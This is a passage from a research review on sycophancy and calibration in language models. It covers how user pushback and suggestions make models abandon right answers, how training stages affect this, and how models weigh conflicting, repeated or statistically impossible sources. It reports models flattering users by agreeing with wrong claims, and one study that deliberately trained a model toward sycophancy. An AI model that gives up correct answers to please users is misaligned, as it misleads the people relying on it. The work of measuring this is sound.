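| After, confidence still 70% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| After, confidence 50% for every answer | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| After, 67% for kept answers and 25% for changed ones | 50% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.70 |

If confidence stays at 70%, the model is overconfident by 20 points. If it drops to 50% on every answer, the model is calibrated again, but its confidence is uninformative, like that of the constant model in the first section. The confidence levels in the last row are possible because 40 of the 60 kept answers are right, compared with 10 of the 40 changed ones. A model with those levels would have good monitoring, since its confidence would be calibrated and informative, but poor control, since it shouldn't have changed its answers. On a two-option question, 25% confidence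 in the new answer means 75% confidence in the old one, and changing back would restore the original 70% accuracy.

An objection can also change the model's confidence in answers it keeps. If the model gave its 60 kept answers only 50% confidence, it would be underconfident by 17 points on them, and counting changed answers would not reveal this.

In many experiments, a scripted objection follows every answer. Real users probably object more often when the model is wrong, so the loss of accuracy in these experiments may be larger than in ordinary use.

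### Where sycophancy comes from

Many assistants are trained on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them to one that is right, the model learns to agree. Sharma and colleagues made the influential case for this explanation of sycophancy in 2023. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that they found sycophancy in five leading assistants of the time on four kinds of free-form task. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports that they traced it partly to biases in the preference data.

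In another early experiment, in 2023, Laban and colleagues asked models "Are you sure?" *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* reports that the models reversed about 46% of their answers and that accuracy fell by 17% on average. The question contains no argument or alternative answer, so the models that reversed their answers were reacting to little more than being asked.

The wording of such a request can strongly affect how many answers a model keeps. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) asked three models from 2024 a set of 187 questions about cause and effect. Mistral Large 2 kept only 13% of its answers after being told "Please think again carefully", but 98% when the researchers first asked for its confidence and then explained that they always ask models to double-check. The corresponding figures were 39% and 65% for GPT-4-turbo,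 and 83% and 98% for GPT-4o. It is reasonable for a model to change more answers after the first request, because people usually say "think again" when they have noticed a mistake, whereas a routine check implies nothing about the answer. But Mistral Large 2 was right 68% of the time, so it had no good reason to abandon 87% of its answers.

Both preference training and the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes it can make a model sycophantic. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training and found that the largest increase generally came during supervised fine-tuning. In the open model SmolLM3, the rate at which users talked the model into wrong answers rose from 24.5% to 53.4% at this stage. The fine-tuned models still had lower rates than the base models they were trained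 from, so SmolLM3's rate had fallen earlier in training. The paper also measured how often models agreed with users' opinions. Most of the increase in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 on this measure came before preference training, which then added 7.2 percentage points in Tülu 3 and left SmolLM3 unchanged.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed 29 families of open models and found that most already yielded to users before post-training. Deference to opinions, scored from 0 to 1, typically changed by 0.11 between the base model and the final one, rising in some families and falling in others. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophantic agreement in OLMo-3 7B more than doubled during preference training. That comparison began with the fine-tuned model, so it couldn't detect any earlier increase. *The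 Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* found one in the same model, when instructions first entered its training data.

Preference training can therefore strengthen sycophancy, as Sharma and colleagues argued, but the model is often sycophantic before that training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds that most evaluations show where sycophancy occurs but not what causes it. None of these results concerns calibration, which could in principle stay intact while a model becomes more agreeable.

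### Calibration before and after pushback

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured calibration separately at each turn of a conversation. They tested three open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, received a message chosen at random from a set of persuasive ones, and answered again. The researchers compared several kinds of confidence, including token-probability confidence, averaged over the words of the answer, and stated confidence. These are the ECEs for trivia questions:

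| | Token probabilities, before → after | Stated confidence, before → after | Token probabilities without the conversation, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 → 0.26 | 0.22 → 0.42 | 0.08 → 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.24 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.58 | 0.24 → 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.10 → 0.15 | 0.26 → 0.31 | 0.09 → 0.10 |

Calibration worsened in all three models, most of all in Llama. Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) from token probabilities also rose, by 0.14 on science questions and 0.11 on real search queries. Llama became overconfident because it changed far more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse, without a matching drop in confidence. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

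In the two-turn experiment, opposing advice usually left Gemma 3 underconfident when its first answer was hidden. That seems to conflict with this result, but both can reflect the same excessive change in confidence. Kumaran and colleagues tracked confidence in the first answer, while Zhang and colleagues measured confidence in whichever answer the model gave last. If a model's confidence in a two-option answer drops from 0.80 to 0.20 when it should have dropped only to 0.63, the model is underconfident in the old answer and, if it switches, equally overconfident in the new one.

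For the last column of the table, Zhang and colleagues took the answer the model gave at each turn and calculated its probability from the original question alone, leaving out the objections. The ECE then hardly changed. They included these figures mainly as a comparison for their own correction method, but the figures also suggest that the error comes from the conversation. When pushback led a model to a worse answer, that answer's probability given the question alone was also lower, by about the right amount. The model still had the information that the new answer was doubtful, but the conversation made the answer look more probable than that information justified.

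ECE doesn't show whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones, and Zhang and colleagues don't report a measure of this for each turn. Some evidence comes from Pawitan and Holmes, who asked models to reconsider their answers and split each model's answers by whether its stated confidence was at least 95. Before GPT-4o reconsidered, 80% of its highly confident answers and 60% of the others were right. Afterwards, the figures were 76% and 50%. For GPT-4-turbo, the gap in accuracy between the two groups grew from 1 point to 23. The third model, Mistral Large 2, also gave confidence ratings that were at least as informative after it reconsidered as before.

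GPT-4o's calibration nevertheless appears to have worsened. Its accuracy was 67% both times, but the share of its answers with at least 95% confidence rose from 40% to 66%. One kind of error increased while another stayed the same or shrank, so a single score can be misleading. The evidence is limited because the experiment used only 187 questions and the user never suggested another answer.

### When the user suggests an answer

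*Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024) is the most detailed study of sycophancy and confidence. In its experiments, the user includes a suggestion with the question ("I think the answer is x, but I'm curious to hear your thoughts") rather than objecting to an earlier answer. In some versions the user adds "I am about 80% sure I am correct", or 20%. The researchers asked each question with a right suggestion and again with a randomly chosen wrong one, so they could mix the results to simulate users who were right 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% of the time.

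They used two kinds of question. The first was forecasting the outcome of an unfinished conversation, such as whether two people negotiating over camping supplies would both end up satisfied. These 800 questions have yes-or-no answers that nobody could predict with certainty. The other 3,900 were difficult questions on logic and academic subjects, many of them with ten options. The table shows how often the models were right, in percent:

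| | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Wrong, "80% sure" | Wrong, "20% sure" | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting* | | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 17 | 13 | 14 | 93 |
| Mistral 7B | 51 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 92 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 58 | 19 | 21 | 22 | 87 |
| Qwen2 72B | 55 | 34 | 35 | 38 | 73 |
| *Logic and academic questions* | | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 42 | 40 | 43 | 78 |
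| Mixtral 8x22B | 55 | 48 | 46 | 48 | 85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59 | 39 | 39 | 42 | 89 |

On the forecasting questions, Llama agreed with 93% of the right suggestions and 83% of the wrong ones, but signal detection theory suggests that it could still tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as it could without suggestions. Counting agreement with a right suggestion as a hit and agreement with a wrong one as a false alarm gives Llama a d′ of about 0.5 with suggestions. Its 62% accuracy without them corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6. Averaged over the four forecasting models, d′ was about 0.3 both with and without suggestions, while the cut-off shifted strongly towards agreement. The models' own evidence still had about as much effect as before, but it was weak and rarely outweighed their new readiness to agree.

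Deferring to the user was also sometimes reasonable. Mistral was right on 51% of the yes-or-no forecasts without help, so following a user who might know more was unlikely to lower its accuracy much.

The models' response to the user's confidence is harder to defend. When users said they were "20% sure" of a wrong suggestion instead of "80% sure", accuracy never rose by as much as 3 percentage points, and for Mistral 7B on forecasting it fell slightly. Taken literally, 20% confidence in "yes" is 80% confidence in "no", so the suggestion should have pushed the model towards the opposite answer. If the user only meant "I'm guessing", it should have had little effect. Yet on forecasting, the models still agreed with 62% to 92% of these wrong suggestions. Sicilia and colleagues consider the response to hedging promising, at least in larger models, but hedging had a much smaller effect than the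 suggestion itself.

### Why a better Brier score can be bad news

Sicilia and colleagues compared three confidence measures with and without suggestions. One was a rating from 1 to 10 that the model stated. The other two were token probabilities, one from an ordinary prompt and one from the prompt that asked for the rating. They converted each measure into a probability of being right by Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to a sample of past answers:

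log[P / (1 − P)] = αZ + β

Z is the raw confidence measure, P is the estimated probability that the answer is right, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the sample.

The Brier score mostly improved when users made suggestions. On the forecasting questions, the score based on stated confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.20 when every suggestion was wrong, and from 0.26 to 0.14 when every suggestion was right. It fell less when the suggestions were mixed. On the other questions, the score hardly changed with wrong suggestions and improved with right ones. Sicilia and colleagues conclude that confidence estimates are generally robust to suggestions and could be used to warn users about errors, including those caused by sycophancy.

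The paper's appendix gives a less encouraging explanation. The Brier score's component O, which depends only on overall accuracy, shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. With wrong suggestions, the four forecasting models' average accuracy fell from 56% to 20%, which by itself would reduce O from about 0.25 to 0.16. This drop of about 0.08 accounts for most or all of the measured improvements, which ranged from 0.07 to 0.10. For right suggestions, the same calculation predicts an improvement of 0.13, and the measured improvements were 0.12 to 0.13. With wrong suggestions, the models' errors became easier to predict because there were so many of them, not because the models' confidence became a better guide to which answers were wrong.

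A more suitable measure here is the Brier skill score, which removes the effect of average accuracy:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the estimates) / (Brier score of always giving the average accuracy)

A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and 0% means the estimates are no better than using the average. On a mixture of forecasting questions with all types of suggestion, ordinary Platt scaling scored between −0.6% and 1.0%, so confidence provided almost no information about which forecasts were right.

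### The SyRoUP correction

Part of the problem is that Platt scaling uses one curve for every conversation. A rating of 8 out of 10 may mean one thing when the user has made no suggestion and another when the model has just agreed with a user who was 20% sure. Sicilia and colleagues' correction, SyRoUP (Sycophancy-Robust Uncertainty Estimation through Platt Scaling), fits the curve separately for each type of user message:

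log[P / (1 − P)] = (α + aᵤ)Z + (β + bᵤ)

Here u is the type of message: no suggestion, a suggestion without stated confidence, a suggestion with 20% stated confidence, or one with 80%. The term bᵤ raises or lowers all estimates for that type, and aᵤ changes how strongly the estimate depends on the model's confidence.

SyRoUP worked best when users were calibrated, so that suggestions they made with 20% confidence were right 20% of the time. On forecasting questions, it raised the skill score from −0.6% to 5.0% for ordinary token probabilities and from 1.0% to 2.2% for the model's stated confidence. When users were right half the time regardless of how confident they said they were, the gains mostly disappeared, and the skill score for the model's stated confidence fell from 0.9% to 0.1%. On the logic and academic questions, the score rose most when every suggestion was right, from 2.0% to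 13.1%, and only from 6.5% to 7.3% when every suggestion was wrong.

These results suggest that much of SyRoUP's benefit comes from accounting for how reliable the users are. If past users who were 20% sure were usually wrong, and the model usually agreed with them, SyRoUP learns to give such answers low confidence estimates. Within one type of message, it doesn't change how the answers are ranked as long as the curve slopes upwards, so it doesn't help identify the better of two answers to equally confident users. It also needs a sample of past conversations with known answers, and it corrects only the confidence estimate. The model still gives the sycophantic answer, unless another part of the application uses the low estimate to reject it.

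A corrected estimate could still be useful, because readers can't easily detect sycophancy from the answer. In a small test by Sicilia and colleagues, six graduate students rated how convincing Qwen2's explanations were. Those written after a wrong suggestion were not significantly less convincing than the others, and only 1.5% of the explanations mentioned the user's suggestion. Showing the model's confidence seemed to help the students discount the sycophantic explanations, but that difference wasn't significant either.

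### Training a model to agree

If sycophancy damages calibration, training a model to be more sycophantic should make its calibration worse. Sahoo (2026) tested this on the open model Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. The training gave the model 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it, 0.2 for hedging, and up to 0.5 extra points for confident language. To control for the effects of further training, Sahoo trained a second copy on ordinary trivia questions with correct answers.

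All three versions then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from school subjects and moral scenarios. The ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the sycophantic version. The increase of 0.006 over the original was well within chance variation (p = 0.38), so the data don't establish the collapse in the paper's title. Sahoo says the effect isn't significant and uses "collapse" to describe where the trend points, but a difference this small doesn't establish a trend either.

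The experiment doesn't rule out that sycophancy harms calibration. The 95% intervals for the ECE are about 0.05 wide, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The training may also have been too weak, since Sahoo's evidence that it changed the model is a small rise in the training loss, and the original model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. The reward for confident language might have changed how the model writes without changing the probabilities of the letters A to D, which the test measured.

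Most importantly, no user disagreed with the model in the test. A sycophantic model could remain well calibrated on plain questions and become badly calibrated only when a user states an opinion, as Zhang and colleagues' models did. Sahoo also emphasises that, after a standard statistical correction, the sycophantic version had a slightly higher ECE than the control (0.042 versus 0.037). Both were lower than the original model's corrected ECE of 0.060.

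### How the user expresses a belief

A user's wording can be evidence of how much they know. "The bridge definitely opened in 1934" implies more knowledge than "it might have been 1934", and a good listener would respond to the two differently. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do the same. They wrote a false version of each of 3,462 facts and expressed it in 19 ways. They analysed 16 open models with up to about 30 billion parameters, including only the facts that each model got right without the false statement. A model counted as persuaded only if it said both that the false version was true and that the real one wasn't.

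Some of the differences make sense. Appeals to an authority were more persuasive than average, while "might be", "my brother believes" and questions such as "Isn't London the capital of France?" were less persuasive. This fits earlier research, summarised in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, in which sycophancy rose with the user's certainty and with first-person wording, and fell when the user asked a question.

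Other differences have nothing to do with evidence. Talking to the model as if to a small child was among the most persuasive styles, and emotional appeals also worked better than average. Commands ("Remember that…") and suppositions ("Suppose…") were persuasive too, but those results are ambiguous. Someone who says "suppose London is the capital of France" is asking the model to accept the premise, so a model that then answers "London" may just be answering within the thought experiment.

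Du and colleagues also found that larger models were generally harder to persuade than smaller ones, and that instruction-trained models were generally harder to persuade than base models. Qwen3-8B was an exception, as its instruction-trained version accepted the false statement 18.1% more often than the base version. The general pattern is another reason not to blame post-training for all deference to users. The study measured only answers, so the models might have lost confidence in many facts without changing their answers.

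To treat a user's belief as evidence, a model also has to distinguish it from fact. If a user writes "I believe the bridge opened in 1934" and asks what they believe, the correct reply is 1934, regardless of when the bridge opened. James Zou and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about facts and beliefs (Nature Asia, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, 2025). Models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. For third-person beliefs, such as "Mary believes that…", the reduction was only 1.6%.

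This error is almost the opposite of sycophancy, since the model insists on the fact when asked what the user believes. Both errors can come from confusing what the user thinks with what is true. Models can also give a user's claims too little weight. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), four open models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers after reading a note with genuine evidence, but only 40% to 56% when the prompt presented the same note as the user's own claim. Yet under pressure from the user, the same models gave up 17% to 74% of their right answers.

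### What researchers have measured in current models

Huang and Zhang ran the most thorough test of current models, with eleven systems that include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They showed a model its earlier answer followed by a line from the user, and repeated the same exchange without that line. Subtracting the second result from the first removes answers that would have changed anyway. On 240 short moral scenarios, a user who stated the opposite opinion had quite different effects from one who merely questioned the answer. The table shows the increase in changed answers, in percentage points:

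| | User fairly confident of the opposite view | User tentatively questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across the ten models in the main analysis, the rankings for the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. Claude Opus 5 hardly moved in either case. Whether one model seems more sycophantic than another may therefore depend on which sentence the tester used to push back.

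Huang and Zhang also estimated each model's confidence before the pushback by asking each moral question 21 times. The effect of the user's line was almost 40 points larger on questions where the model's own answers were divided than on those where all 21 agreed. Sensible control would produce this pattern, since an uncertain answer should be easier to change. But the user's line still made Claude Sonnet 5 change its answer 17.5 points more often on questions where it had been unanimous.

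The moral questions have no agreed right answers, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation when the user pushed back, and it gave up wrong answers much more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without any visible calculation. When the user stated a contrary opinion, Haiku gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

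When Sonnet 4.6 was shown a full, correct derivation as its earlier reply, pushback had an effect of 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 when the reply gave only the value and the verdict. A derivation with a planted mistake also reduced the effect of pushback on the wrong answer when the user merely questioned it. The benefit of a correct derivation was uncertain in a repeat of the test on new problems, so this is only tentative evidence that models are less swayed by pushback when they can see their working.

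Other recent tests also focus on answers. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while false claims from the user changed 15% to 34%. The 4% to 11% range is far below the 46% in the early experiment, but the tasks differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that models have improved. *To Agree or To Be Right?* (2026) comes closer to measuring calibration. It records the confidence of medical image-reading models before a fictitious senior colleague disagrees, and penalizes them more for abandoning a confident answer than for abandoning a guess. It uses only this initial confidence, so it can't show whether confidence in the new answer is justified.

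Developers also publish sycophancy scores. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites Anthropic's system card, in which Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The score covers unprompted excessive praise, agreement and apology, so a model could score well and still be overconfident after changing an answer.

Huang and Zhang's arithmetic records may already contain the data for a first test of calibration in current models. The problems have known answers, and the researchers repeated the exchanges with and without the user's line. The share of repetitions that end in a given answer is a form of confidence, so one could compare it with accuracy and calculate an ECE and an AUROC for each condition.

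## Which source does a model believe when documents contradict each other?

Language models tend to believe official sources over individuals, claims that come with a described method over claims that don't, and information that appears twice over information that appears once. The preference for repeated information is the hardest to defend, because the second appearance is often a copy of the first. Many models also give weight to statistics that can't be right, including some they can identify as flawed when they see the claim alone.

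### When a document contradicts the model's memory

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether models follow their memory or a document that contradicts it. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped a name in a passage so that it supported a different answer from the one the model had learned, and models often kept the learned answer. Xie and colleagues (2023) used a complete, coherent passage supporting a different answer, and models readily accepted it when they saw no other document. According to *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), Xie and colleagues attribute part of this difference to more persuasive evidence. A model's apparent preference for memory or text therefore depends on how the researcher writes the contradicting passage.

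ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark, also measured the model's confidence. Models adopted a document's wrong answer more often when their own answer had a low token probability, and less often when the document's figure was far from correct. A model following Bayes' rule would show both patterns, but it can also spread errors. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches a wrong answer they already considered plausible.

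Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Illusions of Confidence?* that misleading context often changes even the answers that a model seems confident in, those it gives every time. In a pilot test, the open model Qwen3-30B answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 attempts at each. Its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8% when the researchers added misleading context. For example, it always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until other agents in the prompt agreed on Jacob Palis.

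Xu and colleagues suspected that an answer is more robust when the model also knows the facts around it. They collected about eight related facts for each of 2,000 questions and asked the model about those too. Their score multiplies the share of right answers to the main question, p, by the geometric mean of the shares for its m related questions:

neighbour consistency = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

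They then took questions that a model answered correctly every time and compared the lowest-scoring 35% with the highest-scoring 35%. The table shows how much accuracy each group lost, in percent, after the model read one misleading contribution from another agent or one misleading document.

| | Other agent, low score | Other agent, high score | Document, low score | Document, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
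| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.8 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 22.6 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 |

These losses are much smaller than the one in the pilot, but the score clearly helps predict which answers the model will abandon. One reason may be that 30 correct attempts out of 30 is a coarse measure of confidence. A model that gives the right answer 90% of the time has a 4% chance of a perfect run, so the measure can't separate fairly secure answers from almost certain ones. The related questions help distinguish them.

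A model that ignored all documents would have scored 100%, so the losses don't show that the models changed their answers too readily overall. Some of the misleading material contradicted the model's answer, which gives it some reason to reconsider. The rest consisted of true statements about someone else, such as facts about Leibniz in a question whose answer is Newton. These facts don't bear on the question, so they give a model no reason to switch to Leibniz.

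### Which kinds of source do models prefer?

Two documents can also contradict each other about a subject the model has no knowledge of. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested this on 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, most of them from 2024. Each prompt contained two small tables about an invented person, building or other subject, and the tables differed in one fact, such as the person's nationality. The researchers attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user. Because the subjects and sources were invented, neither the model's memory nor a real newspaper's reputation could influence the model's choice between the tables.

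Researchers measured preference as the change in an answer's probability when the prompt named the sources. If a model gives the newspaper's answer a probability of 0.50 without the names and 0.62 with them, its preference for the newspaper is 12 percentage points. They showed every pair of tables in both orders because models also favour tables in particular positions in the prompt.

All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Eleven of them preferred both kinds of institution (government and newspapers) to both kinds of individual (private persons and social media users). Overall, government ranked first and newspapers second. Models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

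For facts such as a nationality or a founding date, an official register is a reasonable default. But the prompts contained no evidence about how accurate any source was, and Schuster and colleagues point out that no ranking of sources is right in every context. The results therefore describe which sources models favor before they have any record of the sources' accuracy.

When the researchers asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the replies didn't always match this behaviour. The stated preference was in the same direction but stronger in 139 of 195 comparisons, and significantly reversed in 38. Asking a model how much it trusts a source therefore can't replace measuring how it uses that source, just as its stated confidence can differ from its token probabilities.

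### Does repetition count as evidence?

Schuster and colleagues next gave the models conflicting answers from the government agency and social media users, and tested three ways of adding support for the users' answer. The table shows how many percentage points each one shifted the models' preference, on average across the 13 models.

| Extra support for the social media answer | Change in preference |
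|---|---|
| A second user, with an identical table | 33.9 |
| The same user's table, shown again | 30.0 |
| A second user's name above the same single table | 6.2 |

Showing one user's table twice moved preferences by 30 points, enough to make all 13 models favour the social media answer over the government's, although by the independence rule the repetition should change nothing. A second user does add evidence if that user found out the fact separately, but naming a second user above the existing table had only a fifth of the effect of printing the table again. Most of the apparent deference to a majority is therefore a response to repeated text. Two people who sign one table may have worked together, which is some reason to give them less weight than two people who post separately, but it doesn't justify giving one person's table more weight when it is repeated.

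These were forced choices between tables, without step-by-step reasoning. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, instead tested news reports, which are often copied. In a sample of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019, they matched 18.9% to a near-copy from another outlet. They then gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, reported by invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the percentage of claims each model accepted.

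| | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

The models had no way to know that these claims were false, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so accepting a claim is not in itself a mistake. But a model should accept a claim equally often whether it sees one report or three copies with the note, because both contain the same evidence. Llama and phi4 accepted claims far more often with the three copies, and the note made no significant difference to either model.

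Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake. It accepted 64% of the claims after one report but none after three copies identified as a single report. When the researchers replaced the note with a table of each report's original source, without instructions on how to use it, Gemini accepted 1%. It seems to have treated the shared origin as evidence against the claim, rather than only as a reason not to count the same report three times.

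*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule based only on the reports' content can give the right confidence both when the reports are copies and when they are independent, because the same reports can occur in either case but the correct confidence differs. However capable a model is, it needs information about where each report came from to get both cases right.

Some current models can use that information when the prompt states it explicitly. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Every report was 65% accurate, and the prompt specified how strongly errors were correlated among reports from the same source. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, and one if they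 are copies.

Shao and colleagues asked each model for a probability, then asked again with an instruction to count each source only once. That instruction is wrong when the errors are unrelated, because following it discards four useful reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost perfectly, and their average squared distance from the exact probability rose by 0.044. Following the instruction exactly would produce an error of that size, so their answers without it must have been almost exactly right. The results show that these models can combine independent reports correctly when they have all the numbers. Recognising copies among ordinary web pages, where no one provides the numbers, is a different task.

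### Statistics that can't be right

A source can also gain influence through the way it presents its evidence. Pradhan and Goley placed four disagreeing sources in a workplace message thread and asked the model for its best estimate. In one scenario, an investment team wants to know what share of customers a company retains. The sources are a senior partner, a bank, an internal analyst and one of the company's customers. The other scenarios are about the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

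Only the analyst's presentation changed. In the retention scenario, the analyst's estimate came in one of these forms:

1. a bare figure;
2. the figure with a plausible method, such as 18 months of data from 2,400 accounts;
3. the same method with a valid confidence interval;
4. the same method with an impossible interval;
5. technical jargon that doesn't suit the task;
6. the same jargon with a statistic attached.

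Suppose the analyst estimates 75% and the other sources estimate 45%, 48% and 45%, an average of 46%. A model that answers 60% has moved 14 of the 29 points from that average to the analyst's estimate, so its Source Preference Index is 14/29, or 0.48. The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, describing a plausible method moved the models' answers most of the way from the others' average to where they ended up when the analyst gave full statistics. Unsuitable jargon had little effect, so technical language alone was not enough. Valid statistics increased the analyst's influence further, and impossible statistics produced about 74% of that further increase.

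The average is 74%, but the scenarios differ widely. The next table gives the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over the six models and all patterns of agreement (calculated from the paper's figures for each model). With equal weighting, each source's share would be 25%. The first column shows how often the models identified the specific flaw when they reviewed the analyst's claim alone.

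| | Flaw identified in isolation | Bare figure | Method only | Method and valid statistics | Method and impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 99% | 23% | 42% | 60% | 47% |
| Advertising return | 8% | 39% | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Disease prevalence | 78% | 37% | 65% | 74% | 79% |

In the retention scenario, where the interval was obviously too narrow, impossible statistics influenced the models much less than valid ones. For Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, impossible statistics had almost exactly the same effect as no statistics, which is what Pradhan and Goley expect of a rational reader.

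The flaw in the advertising scenario is much harder to see. The campaign ran in 14 regions, which can be divided into two groups of seven in 3,432 ways. The kind of test the analyst would use compares the actual division with all the possible ones, so its p-value can't be lower than 1 in 3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reported 0.00003. No model identified this flaw in more than 23% of its reviews, so most reviews probably couldn't have taken it into account.

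The disease scenario is the most troubling. The analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between two noisy measures, though measurement error limits the correlation to about 0.75. In at least 75% of their reviews, five of the six models recognized that 0.97 was impossible, while GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. Yet in the thread, all six gave the analyst more influence when the reported correlation was 0.97 than when it was a valid 0.71.

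The isolation test may overstate what the models know. Its prompt told the model to act as a statistical reviewer and asked for any issues, and all six models criticised every valid claim as well. Pradhan and Goley therefore counted only reviews that named the specific flaw. But this count covers only flawed claims, so it gives a hit rate without a matching false-alarm rate. A model that routinely calls correlations suspiciously high would score well even if it could not tell a correlation of 0.97 from one of 0.71.

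The models sometimes noticed a problem in the thread too. In the retention scenario, Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning questioned the statistic in 29% of trials, but the model still endorsed the analyst in 48% of those. Opus 4.5's reasoning questioned it in 15% of trials, and the model endorsed the analyst in 65% of those. In one such trial, Opus described the interval as unrealistic, then called the analyst's figure the most rigorous and adopted it unchanged. In the other two scenarios, their reasoning questioned the statistic in less than 3% of trials.

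### What instructions to check the figures achieved

Pradhan and Goley then tested three additions to the prompt. A general request to evaluate the sources critically had little effect. The second told the model to verify that each source's statistics were internally consistent. The third and most specific was a checklist of the types of flaw in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for its sample. In practice, nobody could write such a checklist without already knowing what was wrong, but it shows what the models can do with help.

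Pradhan and Goley conclude that the instructions produced blanket scepticism, because models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. Their own figures support a more favourable conclusion about the checklist. These are the Source Preference Indices when the analyst disagreed with everyone else (the checklist figures are calculated from the reported changes):

| | Impossible, no checklist | Valid, no checklist | Impossible, with checklist | Valid, with checklist |
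|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

With the checklist, the gap between the weight given to valid statistics and the weight given to impossible ones widened in all six models, from at most 0.10 to between 0.11 and 0.28. GPT-5.4 came closest to the ideal, since it gave valid statistics nearly the same weight as before and roughly halved the weight of impossible ones. Qwen3 and OLMo gave more weight to both kinds, but the increase was larger for valid statistics.

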